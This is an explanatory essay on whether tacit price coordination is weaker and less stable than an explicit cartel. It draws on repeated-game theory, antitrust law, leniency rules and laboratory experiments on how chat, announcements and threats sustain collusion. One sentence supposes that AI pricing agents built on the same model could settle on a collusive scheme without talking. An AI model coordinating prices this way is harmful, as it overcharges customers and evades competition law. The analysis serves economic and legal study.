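# Is Coordination Without Communication Weaker and Less Stable Than an Explicit Cartel?

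## What separates a tacit scheme from a cartel

Firms that sell the same product earn more in total if none of them undercuts the others. They can avoid undercutting by agreement, which competition law in most countries forbids, or by watching and responding to one another's prices, which is mostly legal. Sellers form an explicit cartel when they use messages to agree on prices, quantities or customers. Tacit coordination means keeping prices above the competitive level without an agreement or messages. Economists usually call it tacit collusion, and American lawyers call it conscious parallelism. The sellers may be people or AI agents that set prices for them.

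Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, a survey of the economics of competition law, describe two firms, A and B, that are the only suppliers of a product. A monopolist would charge $100 for it, and full competition would bring the price down to $40. The actual price stays at $100, and the firms split the sales evenly. Their managers may have met and signed an agreement, or A may have raised its price and B matched it, with neither daring to cut since. Either way, customers pay $60 more than they would under full competition. Executives can go to prison if the signed agreement is in evidence, but the firms have probably broken no law if they only watched each other's prices and responded.

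The example assumes that sellers can reach a price of $100 and stay there without communicating. Coordination without communication may instead be weaker than an explicit cartel and break down sooner. If sellers need to talk to keep prices high, authorities can lower prices by deterring them from talking, even though any coordination that survives leaves nobody with anything to confess. If sellers can do as well without talking, a ban on cartels mostly stops them from talking and does little to lower prices.

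### The repeated pricing game

Economists use the same model for tacit schemes and cartels. In it, n sellers offer an identical product at the same constant cost per unit. In each round, every seller sets a price, and all buyers go to the cheapest seller or split equally among those tied for cheapest. If there is only one round, a rival can gain by slightly undercutting any price above cost, so the price falls to cost. This is the competitive price, at which no seller can gain by changing only its own price in a single round (the one-shot Nash equilibrium). The joint-profit price is the price a monopolist would set to maximise the sellers' combined profit.

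When sellers compete repeatedly and nobody knows which round will be the last, a seller who undercuts today can lose something tomorrow. In the simplest scheme, all sellers keep to a high price as long as everyone has done so, and after a single act of undercutting they all charge cost forever.

How much that loss matters to a seller depends on its discount factor δ, the value today of one dollar of profit in the next round. If the interest rate is R per round, δ equals 1/(1 + R), or less if the market might close before the next round.

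Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the condition under which the high price holds. Let π be the total profit of all the sellers in one round at that price. A seller who keeps to it earns π/n now, δπ/n in present value from the next round, δ²π/n from the one after, and so on, which adds up to π/(n(1 − δ)). A seller who shaves its price by a cent takes practically the whole of π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the price is the better choice if

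π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, or, rearranged, δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the minimum weight sellers must put on future profit for keeping a high price to be more profitable than undercutting. Since π cancels, this minimum doesn't depend on the size of the market.

| Sellers (n) | Critical discount factor | Highest interest rate per round at which the price holds |
|---|---|---|
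| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.875 | 14% |

Extra sellers weaken the scheme because each has a smaller share of the profit to protect and a larger share to take from the others. Even so, the condition for sustaining the scheme is remarkably easy to meet in theory. If prices change monthly and the interest rate is 1% a month, δ is about 0.99, and just under a hundred sellers could hold the joint-profit price, by Kaplow and Shapiro's calculation. Nobody believes that of real markets, and Kaplow and Shapiro conclude that the theory, at least with patient sellers, "proves too much".

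The condition also contains no term for messages. A cartel's promises are illegal, so no court will enforce them, and a seller tempted to undercut compares the same two sums whether or not it has promised its rivals anything. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) infer that the set of possible outcomes in the repeated game is often the same whether or not sellers talk.

Antitrust law depends on the distinction between tacit and explicit collusion, but *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) calls that distinction "largely absent from economic theory". In his lectures, Michael Whinston says he believes that direct communication often does matter for cooperation, but wishes that economists "understood better the economics behind this belief" (quoted in *Review of Michael Whinston's Lectures on Antitrust Economics*, Motta, 2007).

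In the simple model, every seller sees every price at the end of the round. When sellers see neither their rivals' prices nor their sales, communication can affect whether cheating is profitable, because it improves monitoring. In *On Communication and Collusion*, Awaya and Krishna (2016) find conditions under which near-perfect collusion in such a market is possible with communication but impossible without it.

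### Many schemes to choose from

If A and B have discount factors above 0.50, they can sustain a price of $100, but also $99, $70, or $41. More generally, when players are patient enough, a repeated game has a huge number of stable outcomes, from full competition to full monopoly. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems.

Sellers might all charge $100, or they might take turns at being the cheapest. Under turn-taking, the seller at the back of the queue must wait n − 1 rounds but could undercut the others and take the whole market at once, so it waits only if δⁿ⁻¹ + δⁿ is at least 1. Fonseca and Normann put the resulting threshold for δ at 0.62 for two sellers and 0.91 for eight, a little above the values for a common price. Two sellers with δ at 0.7 could run either scheme. But if one thinks they are sharing the market at a common price and the other thinks they are taking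 turns, one seller's planned move looks like cheating to the other.

Sellers have to make cheating unprofitable, and they have to settle on one scheme among the many that would work. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) calls the first problem implementation and the second initiation, and points out that folk theorems concern only implementation. In Green's well-known 1984 model with Robert Porter, a cartel runs without any communication, but Green and Porter say in a footnote that they find it natural to assume the members agreed explicitly at the start.

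Talking is an obvious way for sellers to settle on a scheme. Without it, they have to rely on a focal point, which is an option, such as a round number, that stands out enough for each to expect the others to choose it, or on one seller moving first and hoping the others follow. The standard example of sellers who can coordinate without talking is two petrol stations on the same corner, because each can see the other's sign and change its own within minutes. Green and colleagues accept the example but think such cases are rare. They add that Canadian investigators found petrol retailers telephoning one another to agree on prices and the timing of increases.

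Harrington tries to model how the lack of communication affects collusive prices. His sellers all understand that rivals will at least match a price rise, and that if anyone fails to match, everyone returns to the old price. They do not know who should lead or how high to go. A leader loses sales until the others catch up, and accepts the loss only if the higher price afterwards makes up for it. Near the price that maximizes joint profit, a further rise adds almost nothing to later profit, but the leader would still lose sales at first, so the sellers stop raising prices before they reach it. Harrington proves that the price settles strictly below the best price the sellers could sustain if they could talk.

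That result depends on assumptions about what sellers understand about one another. He contrasts it with a 1985 model by MacLeod in which firms announce price changes before making them, which is already a kind of message, and identical firms do reach the joint-profit price. Theory therefore gives a reason to expect tacit coordination to be weaker, but no firm estimate of how much. Whinston, whom Fonseca and Normann also quote, finds it natural that talking should help firms coordinate, "but exactly to what degree, and in what circumstances is less clear".

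Laboratory markets suggest that the difference between a tacit scheme and a cartel is large for people. It may be smaller for AI agents, since two copies of one model might settle on the same scheme simply because they reason alike.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and courts read this as requiring an agreement. High prices or prices that move together are not enough on their own. Harrington uses the term "concerted action" for the grey area between explicit agreement and tacit collusion, such as when a firm publicly announces a pricing policy and its rivals adopt it without replying. In practice, few courts have found a conspiracy without some evidence of communication, according to the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, whom Harrington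 (2021) cites in *Tacit Collusion*.

Customers sued four American mobile carriers that had raised the price of individual text messages while the cost of carrying them fell. The customers' best evidence was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called his own company's latest increase "colusive". Posner (2015) ruled for the carriers in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*. He read the executive's emails as a complaint that T-Mobile had followed its rivals, which is legal.

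Posner would leave tacit schemes legal mainly because they are hard to remedy. A court can order firms to stop meeting, but it is much less clear what a court should order a firm to do when the firm has merely noticed that a price cut would provoke another. If the court told the firm to charge cost plus a fair return, judges would become price regulators. Posner also worries that a firm entering a concentrated market and charging the going price would be liable from its first day.

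Kaplow (2024) sets out the opposing view, that once economic evidence shows collusive pricing, there is no good reason to require further proof that the collusion was explicit. Posner himself once leaned that way, and as a scholar he proposed fining oligopolists for collusive outcomes. Kaplow and Shapiro describe this proposal, which courts never adopted. The objection about remedies seems strong, but it concerns what judges can manage and has no bearing on how much customers lose.

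The focus on agreement also shapes how authorities catch cartels. Leniency rules spare or reduce the fine of a cartel member that reports the cartel. Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent (2023) explain in *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* that only the first firm to report can escape prosecution in the United States, whereas the European Union also gives smaller reductions to firms that report later. For reports made before an investigation begins, the Justice Department's *Criminal Enforcement* rules also require that the authority has not already heard of the scheme from another source. Reporting second can therefore be very expensive. A member that trusts its partners may stay quiet, but if it suspects that one of them is about to report, it does best to report first, and its partners can reason the same way.

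Leniency also makes cheating more attractive, because a member can undercut the cartel and report it on the same day. The pricing game gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose each member of an explicit cartel faces an expected fine of fπ per round, where π is the joint profit, and that the expected fine disappears once the cartel ends. Keeping to the price then yields π/n − fπ per round. A member who cheats and reports takes π and pays no fine, so the condition for keeping to the price becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/n + f. With two sellers and an expected fine of a tenth of joint profit, the critical discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Without leniency, it would rise only to 0.56, because a cheating member would still risk a fine in that round.

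For tacit coordination it stays at 0.50. The Justice Department's *Leniency Policy* covers the crimes of price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation. A seller that only watched and matched its rivals has committed none of these, so it has no fine for an authority to waive, no meeting or message to hand over, and no reason to fear that a rival will report first. Silent sellers are therefore better placed than a cartel under threat of fines to deal with cheating, but worse placed to settle on a scheme. Only evidence from markets and experiments can show which matters more.

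### Strength and stability

Comparing the two kinds of scheme takes a common scale. The overcharge is the actual price minus the competitive price. Strength is the overcharge as a share of the largest one the sellers could jointly want:

strength = (actual price − competitive price) / (joint-profit price − competitive price).

For A and B, a price of $100 has a strength of 1, $70 has 0.5, and $40 has zero. Cartel cases usually express the overcharge as a percentage of the competitive price instead. At $50, A and B overcharge by 25% by that measure, but the strength of their scheme is only 0.17. The strength scale is easy to apply in laboratory markets because the experimenter sets both ends. In a real market, somebody has to estimate the price that competition would have produced, and economists on opposite sides of a lawsuit seldom agree about it.

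Stability covers how long a scheme lasts and whether it recovers from cheating. Recovery needs separate attention because the simple model excludes it. In that model, one price cut ends cooperation for good, and this threat deters every seller from cutting. Actual sellers cheat, and their rivals often forgive them. Members of the Sugar Institute, an American trade association of the 1920s and 1930s, cheated on its rules and met only limited retaliation, according to a study that Kaplow and Shapiro discuss. In the laboratory, Fonseca and Normann count how many rounds in a row all the sellers hold the top price, and how often a market returns to that price after falling below it.

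A scheme can score high on strength and low on duration, or the reverse. Two sellers might keep the price at $100 for three weeks and then undercut each other, or keep it at $55, a strength of 0.25, for ten years. Outside the laboratory, duration is harder to establish for tacit coordination than for a cartel. A cartel case usually reveals the dates of the first and last meetings, but when sellers don't communicate, an economist has to infer the start and end of the scheme from prices.

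## Laboratory markets with and without a chat window

A laboratory removes that guesswork because the experimenter decides when sellers can talk and reads every message. Experiments also avoid a weakness of court records, which include only detected cartels. Those records leave out sellers who never needed a cartel because they did well enough without communicating.

Fonseca and Normann ran markets of this kind at the University of Exeter with 168 students, 120 of them in the main comparison. Each student ran one firm in a market of two, four, six or eight sellers, and there were six markets of each size. Each of 300 simulated buyers would buy one unit at any price up to 100. In every round, each seller chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. The cheapest seller served all 300 buyers, sellers who tied for cheapest split them evenly, and everyone else earned nothing. Sellers had no production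 costs, and they saw every seller's price after each round. The competitive price in this game is zero (or 1, since prices are whole numbers) and the joint-profit price is 100, so a selling price of 50 means a strength of about 0.5.

For the first 29 rounds the sellers could only set prices, and they didn't know they would later be able to chat. Then they read new instructions, and for another 24 rounds the same people had a chat window open for one minute before each decision. They could type anything except insults or clues to who they were.

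| Sellers | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk | Gain from talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

Prices were higher in all 24 markets when sellers could use the chat window. Practice doesn't explain the increase, because four-seller markets that never had a chat window had an average price of 2.8 in the first phase and 5.7 in the second. The order of the phases doesn't explain it either, because four-seller markets that had the chat window first averaged 89 while they could use it.

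The critical discount factor predicts prices poorly here. After round 20 of each phase, there was a five-in-six chance of another round, equivalent to a δ of 0.83. Four sellers need only 0.75 to hold a price of 100, yet four sellers without chat ended up at 6. Eight sellers need 0.875, so in theory they could not hold a high price at all, but with chat they averaged 55. The formula correctly predicts that larger groups do worse, with or without chat, but it omits communication, which accounted for most of the difference in prices.

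### Why four sellers gain the most

Two sellers already earn about half of the joint profit without talking, so talk can add only the other half, and it adds most of that. Four sellers earn close to none of it without talking, so talk can add almost all of it, and four people with a chat window can usually keep an agreement. Six and eight sellers also earn close to none of it without talking, but their agreements fail more often. With talk, markets of six sold at 99 or 100 in just over half of the rounds and at 0 or 1 in almost a fifth of them, so the average price of 65 is typical of few markets.

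The evidence that the gain peaks at four sellers is weaker than it looks in the table. With six markets of each size, the difference between the gains of two and four sellers just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and the gains of six and eight sellers do not differ reliably from the gain of two. In the last five rounds, the gain was almost the same for four sellers (57.0) as for six (56.1). Fonseca and Normann themselves want readers to rely on the pattern in their results rather than the exact numbers. It seems safe to say that four sellers depend on talk far more than two do, but how fast the gain shrinks beyond four sellers is much less certain.

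In the table, sellers who cannot talk keep 54% of the cartel's overcharge when there are two of them, 7% when there are four and 2% when there are eight. Huck, Normann and Oechssler had found the same drop between two and four sellers in earlier experiments without communication, and summarized it in the title of a 2004 paper as "two are few and four are many".

Silent sellers in the larger markets did try to raise prices. The average asking price was 18 with four silent sellers, 23 with six and 29 with eight. It rose with the number of sellers because more of them were posting high prices as a signal to the rest. But one low price is enough to take every buyer, so in the market of eight, the sellers who signaled lost the round's sales and the selling price stayed at about 1. The leader in Harrington's model of tacit price rises faces the same problem, and in this market the other sellers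 hardly ever followed.

In 14 of the 24 markets with a chat window, every seller priced at 100 in the first round. No market without one sold at 100 in any round that Fonseca and Normann counted, even when there were only two sellers. Sellers who couldn't talk failed to coordinate on 100 even though it was about as obvious a focal point as anyone could design, being a round number, the highest price allowed and the most profitable one.

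### How long a full agreement lasted

Silent sellers never reached a price of 100, so only the markets where sellers could talk provide evidence on how durable full collusion is. Fonseca and Normann grouped the rounds of the talk phase by whether the market price was 100, 99, or lower, and counted how often a market moved between these groups.

| Sellers | Markets at 100 that were still there next round | Markets below 99 that returned to 100 next round | Average run at 100 (rounds) |
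|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 19% | 10.8 |
| 4 | 95% | 9% | 16.0 |
| 6 | 85% | 4% | 4.3 |
| 8 | 78% | 1% | 3.6 |

Sellers could talk throughout the phase, and a full agreement usually survived from one round to the next, even among eight sellers. Restoring a broken agreement was less likely, especially with eight sellers. Two sellers had a 19% chance per round of getting back to 100, so they would need about five rounds on average. Eight sellers had a 1% chance and would need about a hundred rounds, but the phase lasted 24.

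Talk did help in the round right after a seller cheated. Fonseca and Normann found 19 cases in which every seller had charged 100 and then at least one cheated by charging 99. In eight of them, the sellers kept the price from falling further in the next round.

In a market of eight firms, one cartel collapsed after forgiving repeated cheating. It held the price at 100 for twelve rounds. In round 13 Firm A charged 99 and apologised, and everyone agreed to carry on. In round 14 A charged 99 again and B charged 98, and the others forgave them. C undercut in round 15, and A and H did so in round 16. At that point F and G finally carried out their threat and dropped the price to zero. The group never restored its agreement, and the price averaged 38.4 over the remaining seven rounds. These sellers were far more forgiving than those in the simple pricing model, and Fonseca and Normann suspect that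 the sellers' disagreement about whether to punish encouraged the next cheat.

In five markets, sellers took turns charging 99 while the others charged 100. In theory, this scheme is slightly harder to sustain than a common price, but no seller broke the rotation. Five markets are too few to tell whether turn-taking is more stable or whether more careful groups just tend to choose it.

Prices in the largest cartels also fell as the phase went on. With eight sellers, the price averaged 38.7 in the last five rounds, compared with 55.2 over the whole phase, and only markets of this size had a statistically significant downward trend. The averages for the large markets probably slightly overstate the cartel's ability to keep prices high, since prices might have fallen further in a longer game.

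### Markets where sellers choose quantities

In Fonseca and Normann's market, a firm that undercuts the others' price by a single unit takes all their buyers. In many industries, firms instead choose how much to produce, and the price depends on total output. A firm that cheats by overproducing lowers the price for every seller, but the others still sell something.

Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran this version with 180 students in Düsseldorf, in markets of two, four or six sellers. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. The game lasted 24 rounds. This time different people played with and without the chat window, so nobody carried experience from one condition into the other.

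The average price is 100 minus the average total output, and it can be placed on the strength scale. Without talk, two sellers reached a strength of about 0.50, four reached 0.08, and six scored a little below zero because they produced slightly more than the competitive quantity. With talk, the figures were 0.99 for two sellers, 1.05 for four and 0.87 for six. The figure for four is above 1 because they restricted output slightly more than was most profitable for them. The no-talk figures for two and four sellers are almost the same as in the price-setting game, although the rules, the country and the students were different.

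With talk, six sellers did nearly as well here as two, and the difference between market sizes was not statistically significant. In the price-setting game, talk had worked less well with every pair of sellers added. The gain from talk therefore grew with the number of sellers here, from 168 units of joint profit per round with two sellers to 841 with four and 1,308 with six, out of a possible joint profit of about 2,450.

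Some of that growth occurs because competition between sellers who choose quantities gets tougher as their number rises. The competitive price drops from 34 with two sellers to about 15 with six, which widens the gap between the competitive price and the cartel price. The strength scale adjusts for this. On that scale, the gain from talk is 0.49 with two sellers, 0.97 with four and 1.01 with six, so it levels off after four but shows no sign of the fall seen in the price-setting game.

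Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to how much cheating hurts the other sellers. In the price-setting game, one undercutter leaves the others with nothing that round, whereas a seller who overproduces takes only part of their profit, so an agreement is more likely to survive cheating. Working out the best quantity is harder than noticing the number 100, but sellers with a chat window mostly managed it. Fonseca and colleagues counted a round as perfectly collusive if every seller was within one unit of the joint-profit quantity. With talk, this happened in 63% of rounds with two sellers, 67% with four and 49% with six. Without talk, it happened in 23% of rounds with two sellers and never with four or six.

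The quantities also offer a clue to how two sellers coordinate without talking. When one raised or cut output, the other tended to do the same in the next round, with or without the chat window. With four sellers, this pattern appeared only when they could talk, probably because nobody can otherwise tell which seller a change in output is a response to, whereas with two sellers there is only one possibility. Fonseca and colleagues caution that they didn't ask sellers what they expected the others to do, so the estimate may exaggerate how much sellers were reacting to earlier rounds.

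Both experiments bear on an old puzzle about real cartels. Theory says collusion is easier with fewer firms, yet studies of prosecuted cartels, which Fonseca and colleagues review, find no simple link between cartels and concentrated industries. If two firms can get half of the overcharge legally, they may not think the other half is worth the risk of a fine. In Fonseca and Normann's example, with a hypothetical expected fine of 50, roughly half of the joint-profit price, a cartel would have been worthwhile most often in the four-seller markets.

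### Announcing a price without discussing it

Real sellers can communicate without a private chat, for example by announcing a price increase in advance and waiting to see what their rivals announce. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) tested such announcements with 242 students at Chapman University in California. In one condition, the sellers could not communicate. In another, each could announce a single number before every round, at the same time as the others, without having to stick to it. In the third, they had a chat window for 60 seconds. The games ran for at least 40 rounds.

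The competitive price was 54 or 55, and the price that maximized joint profit was 102. In rounds 21 to 40, when sellers had learned the game, average prices were as follows:

| Market | No communication | Announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Two sellers with different costs | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| Three identical sellers | 56.3 | 57.7 | not run |
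| Four identical sellers | not run | 59.2 | 93.4 |

Pairs of sellers who could not communicate reached a strength of about 0.31 here, lower than in the other two experiments. Announcements raised the average for pairs of identical sellers to about 0.52, but results varied widely. Five of the twelve pairs settled on high, identical prices, most of them near the joint-profit price, while another five stayed near the competitive price apart from some failed attempts to raise it. With so much variation and only twelve pairs, the rise in the average price was not statistically significant. Pairs did set the same price more often with announcements, in 9 of the last 20 rounds, compared with 3.5 without communication and more than 18 with chat.

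Announcements had almost no effect with three or four sellers. Harrington and colleagues attribute this to what sellers have to believe about each other. With two sellers, A only has to convince B that A is about to raise its price. With three, B may be convinced but still unsure whether C is, and if C keeps its price low, B loses sales by following A. B can't tell from A's announcement how C interpreted it, whereas in a chat C can tell B directly.

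Even with only two sellers, announcements did not produce steady collusion when the sellers' costs differed. In these markets one firm could make 18 units at low cost and the other only 6, a small difference compared with the 48 units buyers would take at the joint-profit price. Announcements raised the average price, and this time the increase was statistically significant, but the two sellers hardly ever charged the same price and their profits stayed erratic. Harrington and colleagues think the high average may come from repeated failed attempts to start colluding, though buyers still paid more. With chat, seven of the twelve unequal pairs settled on a common price near the joint-profit level, and three others worked out more elaborate arrangements. In one of these, the sellers alternated rounds, with one supplying the whole market while the other sat out.

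### Talking once is not enough

All of these experiments opened the chat window before every round. *How much you talk matters* (Lee and Hoffman 2020, published in a journal in 2025) varied how often sellers could use it. In ten rounds without communication, where the lowest bid won, every group of three sellers fell to zero profit. Fonseca and Normann's price-setting game left a gap between two and four sellers, and this result places three on the competitive side.

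For the next ten rounds, some groups could text before every round, and others only before every second, third, fourth or fifth round. Every group tried to raise the price once it could text. Only the groups that could text before every round sustained the increase, and their prices moved towards the joint-profit level. The other groups could not, even those that could text before every second round. Agreeing on a higher price was therefore not enough for three sellers to maintain it. They apparently also needed to check on one another before each new chance to undercut.

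How this carries over to real cartels depends on what counts as a round. A cartel that meets four times a year and resets its prices at each meeting talks before every round. If its members can change prices daily, it is closer to the groups that failed. The timing of talks may also matter less than the kind of game, because *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) found no significant difference between talking before a repeated game and talking during it.

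Balliet studied a much broader class of experiments, in which each person does best by being selfish but the group does best if everyone cooperates. Combining 45 comparisons, he found that average cooperation was about one standard deviation higher when people could communicate. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. The sellers in the market experiments all typed, so those experiments may well understate how much sellers could coordinate in person. Balliet also found that communication helps larger groups more, which fits the results from quantity-setting markets better than those from price-setting ones, although he had data on few large groups.

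*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) compared nine features of cooperation games, using 2,340 records covering about 230,000 participants. Letting people communicate and letting them reward or punish each other raised cooperation the most. The *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* adds that communication made more difference where individual and group interests conflicted more sharply, as they do in a price war. However, Jin and colleagues found only inconsistent support for an effect of group size on cooperation. The collapse of collusion when the number of silent sellers rises from two to four therefore looks specific to markets, where one defector can take everybody's customers, rather than true of groups in general.

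### Students, short games and total silence

Students may not behave as pricing managers do. Waichman, Requate and Siang tested both groups in quantity-setting markets, and Fonseca and colleagues report that the two behaved alike when they could chat freely. When the experimenters allowed only ready-made messages, managers restricted output more than students did. Lee and Hoffman appear to have recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and their silent groups competed as hard as students did. Across the much larger set of games in Jin and colleagues' analysis, non-students cooperated about as much as economics students. None of these studies involved people who had priced the same product against the same rivals for twenty years, but they give no reason to think that students are unusually bad at silent coordination.

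The length of the games is a more serious problem. Fonseca and Normann's sessions took about an hour, and extra rounds within that hour did not help silent groups of more than two keep prices up. Markets of four or more were near the competitive price within five rounds and stayed there for the rest of the phase. In Harrington and colleagues' silent groups of three, the average price fell from 60.7 in the first 20 rounds to 56.3 in the next 20. Much longer games could still turn out differently, which matters for a firm that has faced the same two competitors for decades. With enough time, people can learn to match each other's quantities, so that cheating is no longer profitable and the others follow a seller who goes back to cooperating.

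Silence is also more complete in the laboratory than in business. The economist Martin Dufwenberg suggested to Fonseca and Normann that sellers outside the laboratory can always talk if they want to, so the silent condition is better seen as an antitrust authority's ideal. On that view, the experiments measure the effect of a perfectly enforced ban on talk, and a real ban achieves less. Harrington and colleagues' results suggest that, with three or more sellers, public price announcements would not close much of the gap between silence and talk. They acknowledge, however, that announcing fares in advance still seems to have worked for airlines, which differ from one another far more than the sellers in their experiment did.

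Silent sellers in these experiments had an advantage, though, because they saw exactly what every rival had done in every round, while real firms often have to guess. *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion* (2019) describes an experiment in which pairs of sellers chose quantities and got only imperfect information about each other's conduct. Without communication they rarely colluded, however often they could adjust their output. When they could talk at the start of each game, collusion was more common throughout. Two silent sellers may therefore be able to keep half of a cartel's overcharge only while each can see clearly what the other is doing.

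## What sellers need to tell each other

Sellers with a chat window can propose a price, promise to keep to it, threaten cheaters, complain or joke. When prices rise after the window opens, any of these messages could be responsible. The difference matters because sellers who cannot talk may be able to replace some kinds of message more easily than others.

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, designed a game to compare the effects of different messages. They recruited 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University and put them in pairs. Each round had two periods, and in each period both students chose a low, medium or high price. Everyone got a new partner after each round, and the students played up to 20 rounds. Nobody could communicate in the first ten, and in the rest the kind of communication varied between sessions.

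### Why only the harshest punishment deters

The table gives a seller's earnings in points for each combination of prices.

| Own price | Period 1, partner low | Period 1, partner medium | Period 1, partner high | Period 2, partner low | Period 2, partner medium | Period 2, partner high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 54 | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Medium | −24 | 45 | 114 | 4 | 90 | 96 |
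| High | −24 | −24 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

Two sellers who both charge the high price in period 1 earn 60 each. If one switches to the medium price, it earns 114, a gain of 54. Without a period 2, this temptation would drive both down to the low price.

Period 2 represents all the later rounds of a longer relationship. If both sellers charge the high price in period 2, each earns 120. This is what earning 60 in every later round is worth today with a discount factor δ of 2/3, since 60 × δ/(1 − δ) = 120.

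In period 2, any of the three prices is stable if both sellers expect it, because neither can gain by switching alone. The sellers can therefore plan to charge the high price if nobody cheated in period 1, and the medium or low price if somebody did. If they plan to punish cheating with the low price, a cheater gains 54 in period 1 but loses 120 − 30 = 90 in period 2, earning 144 in total compared with 180 for an honest seller. If they plan to use the medium price instead, the cheater loses only 120 − 90 = 30 in period 2 and earns 204 in total.

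Partners who don't talk are unlikely to arrive at the harsh plan. The punishment costs the punisher as much as the cheater, and the medium price is the safer choice in period 2 for anyone unsure what the other will do. In the first round, 12% of the students charged the high price in period 1 and 44% charged the low one. By the tenth round, 4% charged the high price and 86% the low one. One group stayed silent to the end, and its prices kept falling. Cooper and Kühn chose the payoffs to make silent collusion unlikely, so this failure is little evidence about silent sellers in other markets, and the game is more useful for comparing ways of talking.

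### From menus to conversation

From round 11, the other students could communicate in one of four ways:

- With a price menu, both partners picked from a list which price each of them should charge in period 1.
- With a threat menu, they also picked what both should charge in period 2 if they followed the suggestion, and what they should charge if they didn't.
- With chat beforehand, they could type whatever they liked before period 1.
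- With chat throughout, they could type before period 1 and again before period 2, when they already knew who had cheated.

| Way of talking | Pairs agreeing on a period 1 price | Average gain from cheating, rounds 11–12 | Average gain from cheating, late rounds | High prices in period 1 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price menu | 51% | 19 | 36 | almost none |
| Threat menu | 55% | 26 | 43 | 12% |
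| Chat beforehand | 98% | 31 | 12 | 72% |
| Chat throughout | 100% | 10 | 35 | no decline |

High prices jumped under all four forms of communication as soon as the students could use them. With either menu, high prices then faded away. With chat beforehand, they fell until round 17 and then climbed back to roughly their starting level, and with chat throughout, they never fell.

Students with a menu agreed less often, but when they did, they nearly always agreed on the high price. They then broke these agreements more and more often as the rounds went by. So much cheating would probably have ruined the scheme even if every pair had agreed.

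### Why the menu of threats failed

The threat menu let students send the message that should make collusion work, a threat to punish cheating, and 24% of pairs with the menu made an explicit threat, compared with 18% of pairs who could chat beforehand. But 90% of the threats from the menu were to charge the medium price, which would cost a cheater less than they gained by cheating. In the chats, students who specified a punishment always threatened to charge the low price.

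The mild threats had no visible effect. Students who received one cheated on 65% of their agreements to charge the high price, compared with 56% for everybody else, and they lost 0.3 points on average by cheating. Students gradually stopped sending threats, and collusion disappeared.

With a menu, partners also send only one message each, at the same time, so they may have lacked the chance to settle on a better plan. Cooper and Kühn (2016), in *Communication and Cooperation*, tested this at Florida State University by letting students take turns sending messages from the threat menu, once or twice each. Pairs reached many more agreements but charged the high price no more often. Partners agreed to treat a cheater differently from an honest partner in only 17 of the 1,140 games with the threat menu.

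The few students who sent such a message seem to have benefited. When a pair agreed on the high price, 44% of students kept to it if neither partner's final message mentioned a different response to cheating, 70% if one partner's did, and 93% if both did. Students chose their own messages, so those who thought of punishment may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Students also punished cheats they had never warned. Most full agreements called for the high price in period 2 whatever happened in period 1. After such an agreement, 82% of students charged the high price in period 2 if their partner had kept to it, but only 56% did so if the partner had cut to medium and 45% if the partner had cut to low. The partner had no way of knowing about this punishment before deciding whether to cheat. Cooper and Kühn suspect that picking from a list makes people think less deeply about the game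 than a conversation does, although they didn't test this directly.

### What threats and promises did

Two research assistants sorted the messages from the original chats by content. Students cheated in 10% of cases when the chat beforehand contained an explicit threat and in 35% when it did not. Cooper and Kühn then adjusted for the other messages and for how both partners had played in the silent rounds. Receiving a credible threat, meaning one to charge the low price, lowered the probability of cheating by 26 percentage points. Students who sent one were 40 points less likely to cheat, and those who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely.

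Only the 26 points for recipients can count as an effect of the message, because a student may decide to cooperate and to send a threat at the same moment, in which case the threat didn't cause the cooperation. Even the figure for recipients is less reliable under the strictest check, which uses the partner's experience in the previous round to predict the messages. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level and is implausibly large. Hearing a promise, an appeal for trust or a reminder of the shared benefits had no measurable effect on whether the listener cheated.

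Threats seem to have worked by lowering the payoff from cheating. Students who had sent or received a credible threat, or had sent a promise, lost about 28 points on average if they cheated, while the others gained about 24. The average gain from cheating could therefore stay positive even though many students had good reason to be honest.

Threats don't explain the first burst of high prices, because students received explicit threats only four times in rounds 11 and 12. An agreement was apparently enough to start collusion, and threats became common only later, as cheating spread and then receded.

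### Telling off a cheat

Chat between the periods should have destroyed collusion. Suppose A cheats in period 1. In period 2, the agreed punishment would leave each seller with 30, while forgiving A would give each 120. If they can talk, both will want to forgive. A can foresee this before cheating, so the threat of punishment isn't credible and A gains 54 by cheating. Neither seller should therefore collude in period 1. Economists call this problem renegotiation.

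The students often forgave a partner who had broken an agreement. In 89% of the conversations that followed, someone suggested returning to the high price, and in 64% of those pairs both partners then charged it. By rounds 15 and 16, cheating gained 35 points on average, yet these students colluded more than any others.

Cooper and Kühn attribute this to verbal reproach. Among students whose partner cheated, 73% told the partner off, often with swear words the instructions had forbidden. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Victims lose no points by reproaching their partner, whereas a price war would lose each partner 90 points.

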